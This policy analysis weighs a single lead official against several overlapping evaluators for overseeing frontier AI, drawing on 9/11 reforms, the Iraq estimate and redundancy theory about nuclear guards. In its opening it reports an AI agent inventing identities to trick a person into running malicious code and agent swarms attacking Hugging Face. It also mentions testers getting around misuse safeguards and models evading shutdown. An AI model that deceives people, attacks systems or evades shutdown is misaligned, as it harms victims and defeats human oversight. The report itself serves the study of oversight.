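Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025 and worked earlier in counterterrorism, applied the argument to frontier AI in August 2026. Her essay, *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), is named after Tenet's description of the system "blinking red" in 2001. She thinks the signs of a coming disaster are often visible, but governments lack a way to assemble them into a picture that prompts action. Her other examples include the engineers who warned about the space shuttle *Challenger*'s seals before it exploded in 1986, and the studies that predicted a tsunami could overwhelm the Fukushima nuclear plant.

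The recent AI warnings she lists include an Anthropic agent that invented identities to trick a person into running malicious code, and an attack on Hugging Face in which a swarm of OpenAI agents took more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them. The second case closely fits the first step of the argument. Hugging Face was dealing with the intrusion while OpenAI was running the agents, and for several days nobody, including OpenAI, realized that its agents were responsible.

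Easterly proposes a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from the frontier companies would meet with the government's top intelligence and security officials to review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including those of Chinese and open-weight models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation of these signals was, and what the government should do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against each, the gaps in knowledge and the steps that would reduce the risk.

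The assessment would go to one senior White House official "accountable for determining what happens next". That official could order more government testing, convene an emergency response and bring the gravest risks to the president. In her essay, Easterly insists that this requires no new agency or law. Her model is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA built under her leadership for technology companies, infrastructure operators and officials to share threat information and plan together. She calls it imperfect but says it proved that fierce competitors will cooperate on security when the government convenes them with a purpose. The collaborative had no regular schedule and nobody who was required to act on its results. The council would have both. In a separate piece for the RSA Conference, the security-industry organization she now heads, Easterly wrote that the greatest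 risk may now be a failure to act on what people already imagine, rather than a failure of imagination.

Before September 11, the government had a somewhat similar official in Richard Clarke, who worked in the White House, chaired an interagency counterterrorism group and pressed agencies hard. In 1998 he ran an exercise in which terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Pentagon officials said they could send up fighters but would need orders from the president about when to shoot, and that no mechanism existed for getting them. According to the 9/11 Commission, the exercise ended without a clear solution. Clarke had imagined something close to the real attack and brought the agencies together, but he could not make them fix the problem. Easterly's official would have more explicit powers. Whether they would be enough depends on how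 agencies respond to an order they dislike, which she does not discuss.

Another difficulty is that private companies hold the most important data, as Benjamin Buchanan, who advised President Biden's White House on AI, told the House Intelligence Committee. He was urging policymakers to move faster, not asking for a single lead. The president could have ordered the NSA to search its database in 2000, but no official can now order an AI company to hand over its internal test results merely by being in charge. The government also has to share some information with companies. Buchanan told Defense One (2026) that private companies have become important counterintelligence targets, and an intelligence agency may recognize a foreign operation that the targeted company does not.

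Easterly deals with this by giving the companies seats on the council. Information would then pass through fewer people between a company's engineers and the official who decides. But without a new law, the companies would choose what to share, so the official would be responsible for acting but have no guaranteed right to see all the information.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would supply that right by statute. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, proposes a new cabinet-level agency with an advisory board of outside experts. The agency would monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities at every stage, including models that a company never releases. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as evading a shutdown command. It would also enforce a ban on superintelligence, which the sponsors define broadly enough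 to include any system that matches human cognitive performance across a wide range of tasks. Advanced AI development would stop until the agency had rules and a review process. A company that tried to evade the bans or the pause could be dissolved, and a person could face up to 20 years in prison.

The head of one agency would then answer for duties that now belong to no one, including the power to stop a release. But the sponsors' main concern is that nobody restrains the companies, and scattered agencies are at most a secondary one. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, says the bill is meant to prevent the companies' owners from building "machines humans cannot control". In their summary, Sanders and Casar do not explain whether the NSA would stop deciding which models count as dangerous, or whether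 Commerce would stop its reviews. If both kept their work, the new agency would be one more overseer. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) found it unclear in September how much support the bill would attract, and Congress has not passed it.

Other proposals fall between these two. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argued for an AI threat fusion center, named after the fusion centers that grew up after 2001. *The president has called for AI leadership. Here's the mission* (Cilluffo and Sellers, 2026) proposed clear accountability at the top and safeguards for critical infrastructure. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, took another view of the Hugging Face attack and set four priorities: better alignment science, management of risks inside the companies, more information flowing to the government, and more capacity at CAISI to test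 models (CNAS, 2026). Those priorities do not include a new official in charge. On the Commission's reasoning, they address only the symptoms of having no one in charge, although an official without information or testers would have little basis for decisions.

In October, Trump moved partway toward a single lead with Jay Clayton's appointment to the task force. Clayton shares the leadership, although *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes his appointment in terms that suggest one person in command. The task force's main assignment is a single report, whereas Easterly wanted a decision every week. Outsiders also still seem unsure whom to address. When Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged a comprehensive approach to AI safety, they sent their letter to both Clayton and the president's science adviser (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds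 Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*).

### One decider as a single point of failure

If one official decides what happens next, that official's mistake becomes the whole government's mistake. Other agencies may also stop checking once they know that someone else is responsible, as the 9/11 Commission found. On August 6, 2001, President Bush was told in his daily intelligence briefing that the FBI was conducting 70 full investigations related to al Qaeda, which he found heartening. The CIA had repeated what the FBI said. Other agencies deferred to the FBI because domestic terrorism was its job, and in the Commission's words, "No one looked behind the curtain." Shared assumptions can also make agencies less watchful when no single agency is in charge, as they did in the estimate of Iraq's weapons.

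A lead official also knows mainly what the participating agencies know. Experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said that without CISA, the task force could have trouble working with the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure. And a government united behind one danger may neglect another. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told Defense One that the focus on terrorism after 2001 drew resources away from tracking Chinese espionage.

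Another worry is independence. In November the Associated Press reported that a White House office had asked staff at CAISI, by then named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to report to it informally. PBS News' version of the story, *AP sources* (2026), described concern that this would compromise the center's independence. ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), called the center tiny and said it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Easterly's official would need a direct line to the White House to act on a test result within days. That line would also let one office bury an unwelcome result, and outsiders would find this hard to detect while the center isn't publishing its research.

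Those who favor a lead official accept that concentrating power is dangerous. The 9/11 Commission called it the most serious disadvantage of its own proposed counterterrorism center, "the reverse of its greatest virtue". To limit the center's power, the commissioners wanted to leave operations to the agencies, let agency heads appeal, and have a law or executive order define what the center could demand. Its director would need Senate confirmation and would testify to Congress. The commissioners did not want White House staff to run operations, because such staff are largely free from the usual oversight and had caused trouble when they tried to run operations in the 1980s. By that standard, Easterly's choice of a White House official is the weakest part of her plan, and Clayton, who holds a Senate-confirmed post, is a safer choice.

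They also reply that dividing responsibility did not produce independent checks. Several agencies held parts of the Mihdhar and Hazmi case for 20 months, and none caught the others' omissions. Easterly's council would at least write down the evidence for and against each scenario before the one official in charge decided, so they could not easily claim ignorance later.

These safeguards work better against an official who does too much than against one who does too little. An agency head can appeal an assignment, but when the official decides that a warning can wait, there is no assignment to appeal. The government lost track of Mihdhar and Hazmi in January 2000 through this kind of inaction. Under Easterly's plan, a council member who thinks the official is wrong to wait has no way to bypass that decision.

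## The case for several overlapping overseers

If a lead official sets a warning aside, another body with the same duty may still act on it. The classic argument for such redundancy in government is a 1969 paper by the political scientist Martin Landau, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Landau thought a government could become less reliable if it cut duplicated work, which administrators of the time generally regarded as waste.

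### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Landau opened with an airliner that landed safely despite a rudder problem. The pilot explained afterward that he had compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau attributed the reliability of airliners to this kind of redundancy and asked why government offices should be different.

He took the theory from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if it has enough spares. Each added part multiplies the protection, so the cost may stay manageable, as Landau argues in a passage reproduced in *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the military procurement blog Acquisition Talk. An organization with no duplication works only if every unit does its job. In the post's example, a process with 100 steps and no duplication succeeds only 36.6 percent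 of the time, even though each step is 99 percent reliable.

Landau also valued duplication as a way to discover errors. He regarded a plan as an experiment, which needs a comparison, and wrote that in an organization with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" nobody could detect an error (Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021)). The Pentagon, for example, was paying an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch, and learned that a launch could cost less than $100 million only after SpaceX built a competing rocket. An agency with a single test of AI models would have a similar problem, because a low score could mean either a safe model or a poor test. If a second test gave a high score, the agency would at least know it had something to investigate.

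### The arithmetic of independent overseers

Jonathan Bendor, who developed Landau's idea in the book *Parallel Systems*, gave the example of a car's brakes (quoted by Farnam Street). Suppose a car has two brake circuits, either of which can stop it, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in a hundred. A third such circuit would reduce that to one time in a thousand.

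The same calculation applies to overseers. Let *q* be the chance that one overseer misses a given failure. A second, independent overseer misses the same share of the failures that the first missed, so the chance that both miss it is *q* × *q*. With *n* independent overseers, the chance that all of them miss it is *q*ⁿ.

If *q* is 0.2, one overseer would miss 200 of 1,000 dangerous faults, two would miss 40 and three would miss 8. The second overseer therefore catches 160 more faults, but the third catches only another 32.

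The overseers need not be equally good. An independent overseer who misses half of all failures still halves the number that get past the others. This makes Landau's argument more attractive for a government short of experts, since even a mediocre second check can be worth having.

Duplication also helps when information must pass through several people. An AI company's incident report might go from its engineers to its lawyers, then to a government office and finally to an official who can act. If each of the four does the right thing 90 percent of the time, the report leads to action only 66 percent of the time. If an outside researcher and the victim also report the incident, each through an equally unreliable and entirely separate chain, the chance that at least one report leads to action rises to 96 percent.

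All of these results depend on independence, which means that each overseer is just as likely to miss a failure when the others miss it as when they catch it. If three overseers rely on the same faulty test, they miss 20 percent of failures, just as one would. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* describes how legal scholars have extended the reasoning from aircraft engines to government programs. Food stamps and a tax credit for low earners, for instance, both relieve poverty, and one may work where the other fails. Independence is easier to defend for engines than for offices whose staff read the same reports. The political scientist Scott Sagan has also objected that people may take less care when they know others are checking.

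### Rival analysts and the Iraq estimate

Overseers must also interpret ambiguous evidence. The argument for overlap here is that rival analysts guard against groupthink, the tendency of a group to settle on a shared view and stop testing it. The best-known example of groupthink is the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, in which the intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program.

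Part of the nuclear case came from Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA and most other agencies thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed many of the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably for something else, though it agreed on other grounds that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research did not find a compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons, and it considered reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa highly dubious. After the 2003 invasion, American inspectors found no revived nuclear program and concluded that the tubes were for conventional rockets.

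The dissenters worked outside the CIA, and the Energy Department had expertise that the CIA lacked. A single merged agency might have settled the argument internally and never told anyone about it. But the dissents did not change the estimate's main conclusion. The public version mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, without identifying them, and left out the State Department's broader objection.

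Overlap among the agencies did not prevent the error about Iraq's biological weapons. No agency dissented from the judgment that Iraq had them, and the claim that it had mobile laboratories to make them came largely from one defector, code-named Curveball, whose story was false. Having more agencies assess the same bad source did not produce more independent judgments.

Supporters of the 2004 reform draw a different lesson from the same estimate. Hadley, Allen and McLaughlin (2024), in *Intelligence Reform*, recall that the views of agencies other than the CIA either did not appear in reports to senior officials or received too little weight. Stephen Hadley and Michael Allen treat this as a reason to have a director who does not also run the CIA. Hadley was deputy national security adviser when the White House used the estimate to argue for war, so he has some interest in blaming the intelligence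 agencies. His point is still a good one, because an independent dissent helps a president only if somebody makes sure the president hears it, and a director with no agency of his own to defend may be better placed to do so.

In July 2010, a month before he became DNI, James Clapper defended overlap when a Washington Post investigation criticized the intelligence agencies for redundant work. "One man's duplication is another man's competitive analysis," he said. The Weekly Standard (2010) agreed that analysts needed competition but pointed out that some agencies' separate analyses of Iraq's weapons had been wrong too.

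Competitive analysis was already official policy under a 1981 executive order. At least two independent organizations were supposed to examine every problem, so that one organization's error would not become the government's, according to an essay in *The Future of Intelligence* (Immerman, Betts and colleagues, 2023) by Thomas Fingar, who later headed the State Department bureau that had dissented on Iraq and then oversaw analysis for the DNI. In practice, Fingar writes, agencies too often treated competition as a race to publish first or to get policymakers to adopt their version. The government dropped the term in 2008. Fingar still favors peer review and independent analysis of the same information, which suggests that the problem was what the agencies competed for.

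Rival sources can also protect leaders from subordinates who tell them what they want to hear. *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) gives an example from the Vietnam War. The New York Times reported that Buddhists had taken over the radio station in Hue, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk telephoned the American consul there to ask whether this was true. The consul said it was not, and that evening Rusk accused the newspaper of lying. Weeks later the consul admitted to Tom Wicker, a Times journalist, that the report had been true. He had denied it because he sensed from Rusk's question that Rusk did not want it to be true.

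President Franklin Roosevelt dealt with this danger by giving agencies overlapping jurisdictions and checking what officials told him against unofficial sources. Landau and Chisholm argue that the messiness many people saw in his administration helped him get reliable information.

### Objections to centralizing after 2001

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, was among the few prominent critics of the 9/11 Commission's proposals in 2004. He argued that the Commission's account of the attacks did not support its plan to reorganize the agencies, and that centralization would lengthen the chain of command and reduce the diversity of views. ISPU's *The Failed Intelligence Reorganization Needs Reorganizing* reports that by 2006 he was describing the DNI's office as a new bureaucracy layered on top of the old ones. Its writer had warned in 2004 that the government would get "more bureaucracy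 without much more coordination".

Paul Pillar, a former senior CIA analyst, praised Posner's critique and extended it in *Unintelligent Design*, an article in The National Interest. He wrote it after the third DNI, Dennis Blair, lost his job in 2010. Pillar noticed that the people who wanted agencies to work more closely together often also warned against groupthink. In his view, the Commission never carefully weighed closer cooperation against the need to avoid groupthink.

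He also defended the existence of separate agencies. The State Department's bureau answers questions from its officials, and the Defense Intelligence Agency serves the Defense Department. Their subjects overlap, but each knows its own department's work, and department heads will want control of their own analysts regardless of any reform. He wrote that cooperation on terrorism depends mostly on informal contact between people who share a mission, and very little on the organization chart.

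Pillar's explanation of the failure to put the September 11 hijackers on a watchlist is less convincing. He attributes it to officers who did not use existing procedures carefully enough or had too much information to handle. That explains some of the individual lapses, but not why nobody was in charge of the case. Pillar also did not oppose every form of central leadership. He thought the cleanest way to strengthen it would have been to give more power to the old Director of Central Intelligence, who led the agency where Pillar had spent his career.

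Other writers asked how much overlap a reformed system should keep. Elaine Kamarck, in a report for the IBM Center for The Business of Government, recommended redundancy as a design principle for intelligence agencies. *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (O'Connell, 2006) weighed redundancy against unification for both the agencies and their overseers in Congress. The two choices are separate, since a government could unify its agencies and still have several committees oversee them, or keep several agencies under one committee.

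### When a second unit is worth its cost

In *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (2012), Leo Blanken and Jason Lepore tried to settle a similar argument about the American armed forces. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had written that "A person performing a redundant task is not contributing to our defense", while the military historian Frederick Kagan called redundancy a virtue in war. Blanken and Lepore thought both claims were too general. They distinguished four arrangements according to whether the units are alike and whether the person in charge can use all of their results or needs only the best one. The table includes their military examples and AI examples added for this report.

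| Arrangement | Units | Results used | Military example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True redundancy | Alike | Best one | Parallel communications lines | Two agencies run the same test on one model |
| Expanded capacity | Alike | All | More armored divisions | More testers use one method on more models |
| Mission overlap | Different | Best one | Nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles | Two agencies use different tests to look for the same danger |
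| Portfolio diversification | Different | All | German fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft guns | Several agencies combine different kinds of evidence about one model |

They then worked out when a second unit is worth paying for. Suppose success is worth *V*, each unit costs *C*, and each succeeds with probability *p*. One unit has an expected payoff of *pV* − *C*. With two independent units, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)² = *p*(2 − *p*), so the expected payoff is *p*(2 − *p*)*V* − 2*C*. The second unit is therefore worth adding when *p*(1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *C*.

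As a rough example, if a model has a dangerous fault whose discovery would prevent $1 billion of damage, and each evaluator has an 80 percent chance of finding it, a second independent evaluator is worth up to $160 million. A second evaluator who always finds the fault when the first misses it is worth up to $200 million, while one who always misses it too is worth nothing. If only one model in 20 has such a fault, the independent evaluator is worth up to $8 million per model. A second evaluator adds little when the first is almost perfect or when both are nearly useless.

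Blanken and Lepore found that duplication can also be the best use of a fixed budget in other conditions, such as when the person in charge cannot judge the quality of the work directly. The government set up the Lawrence Livermore laboratory to compete with Los Alamos on nuclear weapons. When the Navy wanted a small one-megaton warhead for its Polaris missile, the Los Alamos representatives said it was impossible, but Edward Teller promised that Livermore could deliver it in five years. After the Navy tested the missile with its warhead in 1962, political leaders could tell which laboratory had been right even if they did not understand the physics.

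Duplication can also make sense when one agency cannot rely on another's promises. The US Marines keep their own attack aircraft because they believe the Navy and the air forces failed to give their ground troops priority in the Second World War and Korea. For routine services, such as running vehicles, an agency may find that having its own unit costs less than negotiating with another agency every time.

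A leader may also duplicate a chain of command because he distrusts it. The early Soviet army required political commissars to countersign officers' orders, which gave the Communist Party a check on the officers but reduced their authority and freedom to act. The commissars had a veto, whereas the formula for independent overseers covers detection. A government can have several agencies look for a fault without requiring all of them to agree before anyone acts.

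### Several evaluators for frontier AI

The argument favors having evaluators in different agencies, with different methods and interests, examine the same frontier AI models. NSA staff know how foreign hackers break into networks, CAISI's staff know how to test models, and biologists at a government laboratory might recognize a dangerous answer that neither of the others would notice. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts were useful in 2002 for the same reason.

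If the evaluators have different interests, a company or politician could find it harder to get them to overlook a problem. The NSA may want to use a model, and the Commerce Department may want an American company to sell it, while CISA has to defend the networks that the model could attack. A company that wanted a dangerous result ignored would have to win over all three. But the president can pressure all three at once. An evaluator in another country, a university or an office that answers to Congress would be more independent of the White House, though it might find it harder to get access to the model.

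In 2025, two government testing bodies, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, examined OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI reported that CAISI found two security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of the agent's session. The British testers concentrated on safeguards against biological misuse and found ways around them. Each team found kinds of problems that the other was not mainly looking for. This small example supports using different methods, but it gives no estimate of how often both teams would miss the same fault, the number that matters most in the formula.

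Theo Bearman's and Vinh Nguyen's criticisms of the 2026 arrangements support part of this argument. Both want more outsiders involved, but neither proposes giving several federal agencies the same duty. Outside researchers exposed some of the year's AI breakouts, which is further evidence for having more people look.

### The cost of overlap

The most common objection to overlap is waste. Doran cites a 2011 federal audit that found 82 programs to improve teacher quality, more than 100 for surface transportation, and more than a dozen agencies sharing responsibility for food safety. He attributes much of this to congressional committees, which create programs to protect and extend their own jurisdictions. Blanken and Lepore describe similar waste in the 1950s, when the Air Force and the Army each built a medium-range missile. Overlap that arises this way may provide little independence, because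 nobody designed it to.

The scarcest resource in AI oversight is probably people, as it was in terrorism analysis in 2004. Two agencies that hire from the same small group of experts may both end up with weak teams. They would also have to share a limited period of access before a model's release, and the company would have to answer questions from both.

More overseers also raise more false alarms. If three independent evaluators each wrongly flag 5 percent of safe models, about 14 percent of safe models will receive at least one false warning. Someone has to investigate those warnings, and officials who see too many may stop taking them seriously.

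Landau and Chisholm reply that people who cut duplication to reduce costs overlook the cost of failure. During the Apollo program, NASA developed alternative designs in parallel, and a unit outside the normal chain of command reviewed every launch decision. For the space shuttle, NASA cut testing and backups to stay within budget. In January 1986, the engineers' warning about *Challenger* did not reach the official who made the final decision to launch, and all seven crew members died. A conservative estimate put the financial cost of the accident at $3.2 billion, and Landau and Chisholm doubt that checks capable of preventing it would have cost more.

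The comparison is a little too simple, because an agency must pay for checks on every program, including those that would never have failed. Apollo's checks also did not prevent a fire on the ground that killed three astronauts in 1967. Landau and Chisholm accept that spending on reliability has an optimum level. They recommend that independent experts first work out how each part of a system could fail and what would happen if it did, and that managers then add backups where a failure would be catastrophic. A Boeing 747, for example, had three inertial navigation systems, but not every part needs two backups. In AI oversight, the closest equivalent to this analysis may be the risk study that the task force has requested from the president's science advisers.

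## When another overseer adds protection and when it weakens the rest

The formula for independent overseers treats them like a car's brake circuits, but officials know when others are checking. Scott Sagan developed this objection in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article on guarding nuclear sites. After September 11, the United States hurried to deploy more guards at these sites, and experts urged Congress to add still more. Sagan warned that extra guards could make a site less secure through common-mode failure, social shirking and overcompensation.

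### How a backup can make a system less safe

A backup can cause a common-mode failure. Sagan gives the example of jet engines in an extract published in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine makes it more likely that at least one will keep running, but it could also catch fire and destroy the others. Boeing weighed these risks and concluded that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with three or more.

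*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of redundancy in aviation, gives a simplified case in which an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The chance of disaster is 10 percent with one engine and 2.8 percent with two, but it rises to 3.0 percent with three and 3.9 percent with four. The third engine adds more risk of an explosion than it removes from the risk that every engine stops.

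Each guard added at a nuclear site is another person who might secretly work for the attackers. Adding AI evaluators could create a similar risk, because each agency that holds a copy of a model for testing gives spies another place to steal it from. A third or fourth evaluator may find few additional faults but add as much risk of theft as the first.

A backup can damage the system it protects in ways that are hard to foresee. During the Cold War, the US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying over the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland. If the radar stopped reporting, the crew could say whether a Soviet missile had destroyed it or only the communications had failed. Then the bomber crashed about seven miles from the radar. Geoff Forden, retelling the case from Sagan's earlier work, notes that if the bomber had hit the radar, the United States might have responded to a nuclear attack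 that had not happened (*The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Arms Control Wonk, 2009).

Sagan calls diffusion of responsibility within a system of backups "social shirking". *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) applies this idea to NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects that the fault survived partly because there were so many reviewers. He has no direct evidence that any of them took less care. They may instead have relied on the same drawings or tests. Having fewer reviewers would not have fixed that kind of common-mode failure.

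A clearer example occurred over northern Iraq in April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft monitoring the area, did not intervene. In *Friendly Fire*, Lieutenant Colonel Snook attributes this partly to a weak crew and partly to diffuse responsibility, under the heading "When Everyone's Responsible No One Is". Official investigators spent almost two years on the case and identified no single culprit.

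Overcompensation means taking more risks because a backup exists. Sagan cites research finding that safety caps on aspirin bottles led to more child poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away in the medicine cabinet.

Sagan's main example is the *Challenger* accident. Each critical joint in the shuttle's booster rockets had two rubber seals, called O-rings, so that the second would hold if the first leaked. The night before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather might stop the first ring from sealing in time. Four senior Thiokol managers supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The shuttle launched the next morning, and the cold disabled both rings.

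Others have attributed the decision mainly to political pressure to launch, or to rules that made growing risks look acceptable. Sagan thinks neither explains why the managers didn't ask for more data or at least wait for a warmer afternoon. Landau and Chisholm instead blamed the accident on too few checks. Both accounts can be true, because the second ring was a poor check. It was made like the first and exposed to the same cold, so the managers took a risk relying on a backup that was not independent. An AI company that knew three agencies would examine its next model might shorten its own testing for a similar reason, and it would be making the same mistake if all three agencies used the same test.

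Norman adds a danger that Sagan left out. When safety measures get in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers find ways around them, such as propping open a locked door with a wastebasket. A company that had to answer similar questions from several agencies might prepare one set of answers and send it to them all. That would save the engineers time, but the agencies would be less independent of one another.

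### How quickly people slacken

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, agreed that guards should not be treated as machine parts and added to Sagan's list of dangers. A site that expands its force in a hurry may overwork its existing guards, check the backgrounds of new ones less carefully and hold down pay. Interviews with guards suggested that all three had happened at some American nuclear plants after September 11. But Bunn argued that these dangers do not show that adding guards is a mistake, because that depends on how quickly each guard's effectiveness falls as the force grows. No public data existed on this.

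In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn changed only the rule for this decline, so that each added guard multiplies every guard's effectiveness by 0.85 in one version and 0.95 in another. The table shows the resulting chance that at least one guard succeeds.

| Guards | Sagan: lose 15 points each time | Bunn: multiply by 0.85 | Bunn: multiply by 0.95 |
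|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, two guards are best and six are useless. Under either of Bunn's assumptions, a few more guards help and a moderate excess does little harm. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible because many facilities around the world have large guard forces, so the people who run them evidently don't think only a handful of guards is useful. This is fairly weak evidence because, as Sagan pointed out, leaders also add guards to show the public that they are doing something.

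Bunn also gave reasons why a larger force might make each guard more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, but they might stay and fight as part of a stronger force. A larger force can also require two people for any critical task, and can better survive a traitor. One turncoat is a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers, but probably not among 20. Similarly, a small AI evaluation office might find it easier to tell a powerful company that its model was dangerous if another office had reached the same conclusion.

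Bunn proposed settling the question with data from the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already had to undergo. He wanted people outside the guard force to design the exercises, since guards were unlikely to take seriously the idea that they shirked. He also recognized that guards may shirk less than usual when they know they are being tested. Sagan later recalled, at a panel recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), that his exchange with Bunn had been rather theoretical and had made them both realize how little good empirical work there was on insider threats.

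In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation and found support for two of them, common-mode failure and social shirking. In the model, which an earlier conference version describes in more detail, a group of sites has eight guards and needs ten. Administrators notice that security is below target and hire more guards. Hiring takes about three months, and people take about six months to notice a change in security. When the model includes none of Sagan's mechanisms, security rises to the target and stays there.

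To represent common-mode failure, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that managers could properly supervise only ten guards. Beyond that number, infiltrators can join the force more easily, and each one strengthens the attackers. Security improves at first but falls before reaching the target. The administrators respond by hiring more guards, which lets in more infiltrators, until the budget runs out.

To model social shirking, he assumed that guards became less effective when a site had more of them than it normally needs. Each guard is 70 percent as effective as before when there are 20 percent too many, and 60 percent as effective when there are 50 percent too many. Effectiveness never drops below 55 percent. At a site that needs ten guards, 12 therefore do the work of only 8.4, and it takes between 17 and 18 to do the work of ten. By itself, shirking made security expensive but did not stop it from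 reaching the target. Combined with infiltration, it made the collapse worse, because administrators had to hire even more people whom they could not supervise.

Administrators who felt secure opened more risky facilities, then hired guards for them, and security stayed near its target level. This overcompensation alone did not make the system backfire, but the expansion used up the safety margin and left the system vulnerable to infiltration, even if the attackers had been weak at the start.

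These results follow from the assumptions, not from observations of real guards. For instance, the finding that shirking is merely wasteful depends on the assumption that effectiveness never falls below 55 percent. If it could fall to zero, as in Sagan's illustration, no amount of hiring would make up for the shirking. Probably the most useful result is that security reached its target, even with all three mechanisms at work, when Ghaffarzadegan let managers' capacity to supervise grow with the guard force. In government, this would mean that each new AI evaluator needs some additional central staff to check its work and compare its results with the others'.

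### Adding a shared blind spot to the formula

The formula for independent overseers can include both common-mode failure and shirking. Let *c* be the share of failures that no overseer can see, however hard they look, perhaps because they all use the same flawed test. For every other failure, *q* is again the chance that one overseer misses it, independently of the rest. The chance that all *n* overseers miss a failure is then

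*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ⁿ

If every overseer misses the same 5 percent of failures (*c* = 0.05) and each independently misses 20 percent of the rest (*q* = 0.2), one overseer misses 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24 percent of all failures. Three equally careful overseers together miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or 5.8 percent. But if the three become less careful because they rely on one another, and *q* rises to 0.6, they miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.216, or 25.5 percent, which is slightly more than one careful overseer misses, at three times the cost.

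Three overseers break even with one when *q*³ equals 0.2, which means *q* is about 0.58. The size of the shared blind spot doesn't change this, since it affects both arrangements equally. The break-even point is about 0.45 with two overseers and about 0.72 with five. Each of three overseers could therefore slacken from catching 80 percent of the visible failures to catching about 42 percent before the government would do better with one careful overseer. Even before that point, the two extra overseers might not be worth their cost.

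Adding overseers cannot reduce the share of missed failures below the blind spot, *c*. With *c* at 0.05, a fourth careful overseer reduces that share only from 5.8 percent to 5.2 percent. Keeping three overseers and shrinking the blind spot to 2 percent reduces the share to 2.8 percent. A government that already has three evaluators should probably spend any additional money on a different kind of test. A fourth evaluator would be worth funding only if it could detect some failures that the others cannot.

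Nobody has measured *c* or *q* for the agencies that test frontier AI, so these figures show only how the quantities interact. The figures also leave out false alarms, which become more common as a government adds overseers. A government can reduce false alarms by acting only when at least two of three overseers agree. Downer recounts that John von Neumann's original scheme for building reliable computers used a similar rule. Several identical machines received the same data, and the system accepted the answer that most of them gave.

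| Arrangement | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One careful overseer | 24.0% | 5.0% |
| Three careful overseers, any one can raise the alarm | 5.8% | 14.3% |
| Three careful overseers, two must agree | 14.9% | 0.7% |
| Three slack overseers, any one can raise the alarm | 25.5% | 14.3% |
| Three slack overseers, two must agree | 66.6% | 0.7% |

The table uses the same values of *c* and *q* as before and assumes that each model has at most one dangerous fault and that each overseer, careful or slack, wrongly flags 5 percent of safe models. If the overseers are careful, requiring two to agree catches more dangerous models and wrongly flags fewer safe ones than relying on a single overseer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous. When any one of three careful overseers can raise the alarm, they flag 47 of the dangerous models and about 135 safe ones.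 When two must agree, they flag 43 dangerous models and only 7 safe ones. But if the overseers have slackened, requiring two to agree means they miss two-thirds of the dangerous models. An official who is tired of false alarms can therefore reasonably wait for a second opinion only if the second office has really examined the model.

### Who acts when everyone can see the problem

Even when several agencies notice a dangerous model, each may prefer that another deal with it. An agency that tells a powerful company to delay a release could lose political support or a useful relationship, while every agency would benefit if the danger were removed. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this kind of situation the volunteer's dilemma in 1985.

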